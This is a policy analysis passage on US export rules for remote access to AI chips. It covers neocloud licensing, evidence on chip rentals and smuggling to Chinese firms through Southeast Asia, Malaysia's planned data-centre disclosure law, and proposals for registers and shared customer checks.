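The rule also sets an import cutoff of zero for five countries. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. The requirement applies to any use, and no small-order exception has replaced the old one, so even a single server with eight H100s needs a licence. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or other penalties.

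American companies and their foreign subsidiaries don't need these licences. If Microsoft buys chips for a site in Malaysia, the seller only has to send BIS a report by the first business day of the next month. A Malaysian neocloud that orders the same servers, or a European one such as Nebius, has to wait for BIS to decide, with no guarantee of approval.

Local neoclouds could lose a lot of business this way. An AI company that needs chips in Kuala Lumpur next month may choose a provider that is sure to get them, and lenders may hesitate to finance a data centre whose servers need US government permission. American neoclouds benefit as much as the hyperscalers, since the exclusion depends on where a provider is headquartered and has no size test. The exclusion resembles the Diffusion Rule's preference for large approved operators, but a small American company no longer has to apply for special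 status.

The exclusion could make the market easier for a regulator to oversee. If American companies own more of the capacity in these countries, a rule on American operators covers more of it. The monthly reports also list each shipment's product, quantity, TPP, destination, buyer and the buyer's ultimate parent. BIS will therefore have better figures on American-owned chips in these five countries than anyone outside the government has for most of the world.

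WilmerHale points out that the 12-million limit has no exception for data centres that American companies run, so Microsoft could import chips into Malaysia without a licence but couldn't then rent 758 H100s there to a Chinese company.

BIS can add other countries, and Holland & Knight also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies. Malaysia is planning its own rule. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The rule would cover chips from any supplier, including those that arrived before the American rule.

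### Ninety days for existing customers

Operators that already serve restricted customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Applying by then isn't enough, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes, so an operator could lose a customer because BIS was slow. Operators without a licence risk "future export restrictions", which could cut off a growing neocloud's supply of Nvidia chips.

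This part covers data centres that provide a "significant volume of compute power" but doesn't define the phrase. BIS probably means 12 million TPP, but an operator that rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company can't be sure, and it has to decide within weeks whether to apply.

Nobody has published the number of operators that need these licences. BIS will have to judge each application individually, and a small office could easily fall behind if a few hundred arrive at once. To avoid the wait, an operator might prefer to cut its restricted customers to 757 H100s, which it can do without approval.

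### The dispute over legal authority

BIS advised in 2009 that cloud computing fell outside the export rules and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The law firm thinks the new rule narrows this position without overturning it completely.

The argument for the rule is that BIS still regulates hardware. American chips remain subject to US export law after they leave the country, and BIS can set conditions on how buyers use them. BIS already restricts sales to Chinese companies, and renting chips gives those companies much of the benefit of owning them. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions.

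Critics can reply that the chips don't move or change owner when a data centre in Spain signs a Chinese customer. The customer receives only the results of its computations, so calling this a transfer stretches the word. BIS also weakened its case when it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers that Congress hasn't passed. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licences for existing data centres are supposed to lift.

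BIS's claim that the 50% test has applied since 2023 is even more controversial. If it is correct, many operators may have broken the law while relying on BIS's published advice. BIS tells them to report themselves, but Morrison Foerster calls its claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable", so an operator that does could be admitting to something that was legal at the time.

BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which may make the rule harder to defend in court. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Judges may give less weight to an agency's expertise if the agency didn't do the work, though unusual authorship doesn't make a rule unlawful.

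The duties on sellers look much safer in court than those on data centres. A new shipment of chips from the US is plainly an export, and BIS has long required sellers to find out how buyers will use their exports. If a court removed only the duty on operators that already have their chips, sellers would still have to ask operators about their customers before each new sale. Operators that kept expanding would still face those questions, but those that stopped buying could rent to anyone. Few foreign operators are likely to bring such a case, because BIS also decides whether they can buy more American chips.

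## Finding and reaching the providers a rule leaves out

A rule that binds only large operators fails if the customers they turn away can rent the same chips from smaller operators. Nobody has yet seen how customers respond to such a rule, because the US rule on remote access has only just taken effect. The closest evidence comes from Chinese companies, which lost the right to buy the best American AI chips in October 2022 but could still rent them abroad.

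### Chinese demand and Southeast Asia

Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), also using Taiwanese trade data, puts the March 2025 figure at $2.4 billion, so the exact level is uncertain, though exports clearly grew. It also cites a post on X, according to which Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics chips in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024.

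These imports don't show who uses the chips. Some chips may only pass through Malaysia, because the server maker Supermicro can ship up to 5,000 racks a month from its plant in Johor, according to TrendForce (2025). Some buyers were hurrying to get chips before the Diffusion Rule took effect. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* also quotes a Malaysian finance minister as saying that Western hyperscalers have data centres in Malaysia and use them mostly for their own work.

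People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. At the Abilene ratio of 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt, that half could power about 600,000 H100-equivalents. The real number must be lower, because many of these data centres also hold ordinary servers.

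ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Aolani has existed only since late 2023 and has rented H100s to ByteDance since February 2025. ByteDance also got access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway through the British neocloud Nscale, according to a company filing reported in Morales (2026), *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. Tencent will use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia, also through Nscale, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

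| Operator and customer | Chips | H100-equivalents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aolani, ByteDance | 36,000 B200s | 82,000 | Unnamed sources; a plan, not a confirmed delivery |
| Nscale, ByteDance | Over 2,000 B200s | Over 4,500 | Company filing |
| Nscale, Tencent | 6,000 GB300s | 13,600 | Unnamed sources |

Nvidia considered such rentals legal, but BIS now argues that some of them were never legal. All three exceed the November 2026 rule's limit of 12 million TPP, and even the smallest is about six times the limit.

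The Aolani plan shows how a small provider can take on a very large customer. The company had about $100 million of hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, and the new cluster would cost around $2.5 billion. At the mid-2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, $100 million would buy about 3,200. A rule with a cutoff of 8,000 H100s would have left Aolani out until the new machines arrived, when that one order would have made it one of the larger neoclouds in the world.

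But large providers served the same demand. Epoch AI mentions in passing that ByteDance is an AI cloud customer of Oracle, so a refusal by every hyperscaler can't be why ByteDance turned to Aolani and Nscale. It may have needed more chips than Oracle could supply, or found a better price. Other Chinese companies became operators themselves. Alibaba opened its third Malaysian data centre in July 2025, and Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies are expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

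The evidence therefore supports only part of the claim. Customers who couldn't buy chips rented them, and new providers grew quickly to serve those customers. There is no evidence yet that customers went to small clouds because large ones refused them, since the large clouds were mostly free to accept them.

### Smuggled chips

Some Chinese buyers got the chips themselves. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total for 2024 and 2025 at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The median estimate is 660,000, which is about 3% of the world's compute and more than xAI owned at the time. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

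Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. The first starts with publicly alleged cases, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that reporters and investigators detect about a quarter of smuggled chips, but allows for a range of 10% to 80%. This gives a median of 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, which gives 700,000.

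The first estimate depends heavily on two cases. US prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counts another 111,000 from press reports about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The two cases make up 89% of the alleged total, and no court has ruled on most of it.

The combined range is also probably too narrow, because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two estimates as if their errors were independent. The low end of the combined range is 290,000, while the low ends of the two estimates are 180,000 and 230,000. Still, Epoch AI's figure of 169,000 smuggled chips for 2024 is broadly in line with an earlier estimate of about 140,000 from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

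Epoch AI thinks most smuggled chips pass through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. This matters for a rule on operators because a duty on a small cloud's customers doesn't cover a chip that has left that cloud for China. Smuggling and renting also seem to replace each other. Oh (2026), of the South Korean news agency Newspim, relays the Financial Times' account that Chinese technology companies relied more on foreign clouds as fewer smuggled chips came in. The claim comes without figures, but it is the most direct evidence that closing one route sends buyers to another.

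Trade statistics provide a separate check for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Large-scale smuggling would produce such a gap, although differences in how the two countries classify goods could explain some of the $3.2 billion. The cases anyone has traced add up to far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth a total of about $13.4 million.

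### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and soon became one of Southeast Asia's biggest buyers of Nvidia hardware. It rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. The table sorts the main claims about the company by the evidence for them.

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
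| It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion | Bloomberg's reporting, including trade records |
| Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at its sites | Bloomberg's account of Nvidia's count |
| Many of the other 50,000 went to China | An allegation; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| It poses a "significant risk" of diverting chips | BIS's judgement about risk, not a finding that diversion took place |

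American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list the following month, according to Business Standard's *Why has US put Nvidia-linked Megaspeed on trade blacklist?*. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, until 23 November 2026. It also listed six other firms in the region, including an Alibaba subsidiary, and Alibaba denies that the subsidiary diverted any chips (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). The Justice Department has an open criminal investigation but hasn't charged Megaspeed.

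Even if every allegation is false, the case shows how large an unlisted operator can be. If the 86,000 chips at its sites were all H100s, Megaspeed still ran about 1.5 times as much compute as the average for the 15 neoclouds ranked behind CoreWeave. A regulator looking for compute that a rule misses should probably start with a few fast-growing firms, such as Megaspeed and Aolani, rather than with firms far down a list of neoclouds.

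### What slows customers down

Spare capacity is scarce. In the middle case estimated earlier, the unlisted owners together had 326,000 H100-equivalents available to rent at the end of 2025. ByteDance's order in Malaysia would have taken a quarter of that, and ByteDance needed the chips in one place. That is presumably why Aolani planned to buy new chips.

A customer who can wait and pay in advance can order new machines as well as use those available today. ByteDance had reportedly already made some of the first payments. But ordering takes months and requires a willing seller, and sellers became much more cautious in late 2026. Nvidia has told its partners in Southeast Asia that it is temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

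Long contracts slow customers' moves between large clouds and small operators, in either direction. A customer with a five-year contract at a large cloud has little reason to leave until the cloud refuses it service. But once the customer has signed with a small operator, a new rule may not affect it for years unless the rule covers existing contracts, as the American rule does.

Some training runs are unlikely to move to providers outside the rule, because a provider with slow links between its chips is a poor host for a large run. But a new provider can buy good networking equipment along with the chips. Aolani ordered 500 racks that each link 72 chips, the same kind of machine that the largest American companies use, though it is unclear whether its staff could run them well.

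### Signs of movement

A regulator can't watch every small operator closely, but four kinds of record could show it where to look.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New chip sales, by buyer | A small firm about to become a large one | Who will use the chips |
| Imports and exports | Chips that leave again, or that nobody registered | Chips inside goods with vague labels |
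| Power use | Chips that a firm claims to run but can't be running | The type of chip, and the customer |
| Customers' ownership | A foreign parent behind a local subsidiary | False answers, and work for someone else |

Sales records give the earliest warning, because firms order machines months before they start running them. Nvidia's public statements about groups of customers are too coarse to show whether a new firm in Johor has just ordered 36,000 chips.

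Power records are more useful for disproving an operator's claim than for counting its chips. *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports Tom's Hardware's argument that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips at a site from its electricity use alone. But suppose an operator claims to be running 50,000 chips that nobody can find. If 80% are B200s and the rest are H100s, they would need around 100 megawatts, based on the figures Epoch AI uses for CoreWeave. That is about 7% of Malaysia's data-centre capacity, so the electricity company should know whether anyone is using it.

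Ownership records matter because the name on the contract is often unfamiliar. Nscale's customer in Norway was Spring (SG), a Singapore company that belongs to ByteDance. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but the main filing for Nscale's planned US share sale didn't mention its owner. Checking only the customer's address would not have revealed the link to ByteDance either.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

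A government may know little about its data centres at the start, as Malaysia's experience shows. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a law that would make data centres disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The country had approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 were operating.

The plan has since narrowed to cover only chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), so a data centre full of Chinese-made chips wouldn't have to declare them. That is enough to help the United States enforce its own rule, but it won't produce a full count of the country's compute.

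Malaysia has also not required data centres to say who their customers are, and confidentiality agreements cover most of these customer relationships. The ministry now wants to collect customer information, but when the minister answered questions in late November, operators had given it none about their Chinese customers. The data-centre bill should reach parliament in 2027. Operators that serve Chinese companies must get their American licences by 17 February, so the first round of licensing will probably be over before Malaysia has a law to check them against.

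On 1 December Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips". The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he has asked the US government for a list of buyers to build a public registry. Malaysian officials lack this information because the country requires no licence to import AI chips. Since July 2025 anyone sending American AI chips out of Malaysia has needed a permit, but with no record of imports, officials can't tell when chips leave without a permit.

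The minister said on 12 November that some tenants had rented space in data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. Six days later, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, he said that Malaysia hadn't received evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in violation of American rules. Both statements could be true, since not every re-export violates those rules, but a government with proper records wouldn't need another country to send it the evidence.

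A list of 117 projects would also miss tenants in other companies' buildings, such as Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The law will be much more useful if landlords have to name every tenant with AI chips, and each tenant then has to report its own chips and large customers. The announced plan doesn't settle whether operators must report chip models and serial numbers, or whether anyone will inspect the sites.

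Malaysia also depends on help from abroad. BIS now requires a licence for every sale of advanced chips to a non-American buyer in Malaysia, so it will soon have the names that Johari wants, at least for new orders. But BIS may be slow to share them. Singapore's authorities said that they "received limited information or assistance" from the US in a 2025 investigation that included Megaspeed.

### A simple register with tiers

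A register that collects a few facts from every small operator would have given Malaysia most of what it lacked. The regulator could then impose the expensive duties only on operators that are large or have a large customer. The cutoffs below come from the earlier calculations.

| Who | What it would have to do |
|---|---|
| Any firm that rents out or resells AI chips | Register its name, owners, sites, suppliers and number of chips |
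| A registered firm with a customer above 758 H100-equivalents | Also identify that customer and its ultimate owner |
| Any firm that runs more than 8,000 H100-equivalents, even only for itself | Also keep usage records, report very large training runs and accept inspections |

Registration should cost about as much as the yearly certification in Commerce's 2024 proposal, which was between $1,729 and $3,617. For a neocloud with 100 H100s, that is 0.1–0.3% of revenue. Unlike that proposal, the first tier would leave out ordinary web hosts.

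A yearly update wouldn't be enough for a firm like Aolani, which planned to expand its hardware about 25-fold with one order. Operators should have to report any order that will take them into a higher tier at the time they place it. The regulator would then have some months to prepare, and the operator could set up its customer checks before the machines arrive.

The weakness of a register is that dishonest firms may not sign up. But an unregistered firm is easier to punish than an undisclosed customer, because the regulator only has to prove that the firm rented out chips without being on the list.

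### Lessons from money-transfer businesses

The United States has tried a similar approach with money-transfer companies, cheque cashers and currency exchangers. Since the end of 2001, most have had to register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and renew every two years. A corner shop that only sells transfers for a company like Western Union doesn't register. Instead, Western Union keeps a list of its agents, which it updates every January and gives to FinCEN on request. The list also shows the months in which each agent handled more than $100,000 of the company's business.

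This industry also had a few large firms and a great many small ones. In a 1997 study for FinCEN, the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand counted roughly 158,000 outlets, but no more than eight companies accounted for most of the business, largely through agents. Because those companies had to keep the lists of agents, FinCEN did not have to register every shop.

The rules were poorly enforced. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that the tax authority had identified about 107,000 businesses that might be non-bank financial institutions, a category that includes money-transfer firms. Officials agreed that they had missed others. Many small businesses found it hard to tell whether the rules covered them. Inspectors examined fewer than 3.5% of the known firms in 2005, a rate of less than one inspection per firm every 28 years.

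A compute regulator would have an easier job than FinCEN because it would have hundreds of firms to inspect, not a hundred thousand. If 300 were registered, it could inspect each one every three years by visiting 100 a year. It could also check the register against chip sales, whereas FinCEN had no comparable list of businesses that might need to register. Resellers that own no chips are the exception, since they are more like the corner shops FinCEN had to find. The agent list is a good model for them. Each operator would keep a list of its resellers and how much compute each sells. An independent reseller that buys from several operators should register itself, since no single supplier sees all its business.

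In 2005 American regulators brought banks into enforcement by telling them to confirm that money-transfer customers had registered where the law required it. Chip sellers could likewise check whether cloud operators have registered and refuse to supply those that haven't. But many banks found it simpler to close the accounts of money-transfer businesses, including honest ones. Chip sellers could also drop legitimate customers, and Nvidia may have started to. It has cut the number of Asian companies it allows to buy its AI chips by more than half this year, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*.

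### Ownership records from chip sellers

Chip sellers could also keep a running record of who owns each chip. A buyer would report any resale to the seller, with the serial numbers, and the regulator could compare the record with what operators declare. Reporters used a similar method to find the apparent gap at Megaspeed, comparing its imports with Nvidia's count of the chips at its sites.

The record has to follow chips through the companies that build them into servers. Megaspeed appears to have bought from the server maker Aivres as well as from Nvidia directly, and Aivres was also due to supply Aolani. If Nvidia recorded only its direct customers, the record would often end at the server maker.

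An ownership record also needs an outside check. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors accuse the seller's employees of working with the buyers. If the accusation is true, those employees could have entered false names in such a record. Physically inspecting a random sample of chips would help, as would having the new owner confirm each transfer separately. Neither would do much about chips already smuggled into China, where American inspectors can't look for them.

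### Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers

A supplier can also set its own conditions. The best-known example is Nvidia's reported 51% minimum for non-Chinese business. The Financial Times first reported it on 3 November 2026, citing five unnamed sources, and almost every later account relies on them. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* notes that Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report, and The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* says Reuters couldn't immediately verify it.

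The sources largely agree that Nvidia's sales staff introduced the condition by word of mouth during the summer, and that it applied to cloud companies worldwide but only to new contracts. They differ on what the percentage measures. Some describe it as a share of services, while TechRadar describes it as a share of revenue. Nvidia probably did set some limit of this kind, but a regulator couldn't enforce an unwritten condition.

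A percentage limit also controls the wrong quantity, because it restricts the Chinese share of a provider's business rather than the amount. Nscale reportedly has about $3 billion of contracts with Chinese companies and a $45 billion contract with Anthropic. Based on those two figures alone, its Chinese business would be about 6% of the total, even though one Chinese customer provided most of its revenue a year earlier. Nscale can meet the condition without turning away any Chinese customers, while a small Singaporean cloud with fewer American contacts may have to refuse some. One such company told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States.

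Nvidia does have power over its customers, and it stopped supplying Megaspeed 17 months before the US government blacklisted the company. But it had earlier approved Megaspeed as a partner, and The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asking whether Nvidia had known its client. Nvidia also has mixed motives, because it loses a sale each time it refuses an operator. Higher prices in China add to the pressure. A B300 "rack", probably a server with eight chips, costs about $600,000 internationally but sold for about $2.8 million in China in October.

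A regulator should therefore use suppliers' power but set the conditions itself. It could publish the limit and the unit, apply both to every chip seller, and let a refused operator appeal. Otherwise a small neocloud could lose its chip supply because of a rule it has never seen and can't challenge.

### Sharing the customer checks

Small operators could also share the work of identifying customers. An approved service would check a company and its owners once, establishing, for example, that Spring (SG) belongs to ByteDance, and every operator the company rents from could rely on the result. If a thorough review costs $4,500, the top of the banking range, and four operators split the cost, each pays $1,125.

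A service that also received the rented amounts would bring a greater benefit, because it could add up a customer's orders across operators. A customer who splits an order among four operators looks small to each of them. The service could notify operators only that a customer had passed a limit, so they wouldn't have to see each other's customer lists. A Malaysian analyst quoted in The Straits Times made a similar point when he called for a secure, confidential reporting system.

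Such a service would be a target for spies and thieves, since it would hold records of who rents compute from whom. One bad check would also let a customer in at every operator that relies on the service. The regulator would have to audit the service more strictly than it audits any small operator, and it shouldn't let operators ignore obvious warning signs just because a customer has a certificate. The regulator would also have to make membership a condition of registration, because a shared total is of little use if the operators most willing to take a doubtful customer don't report to the service.
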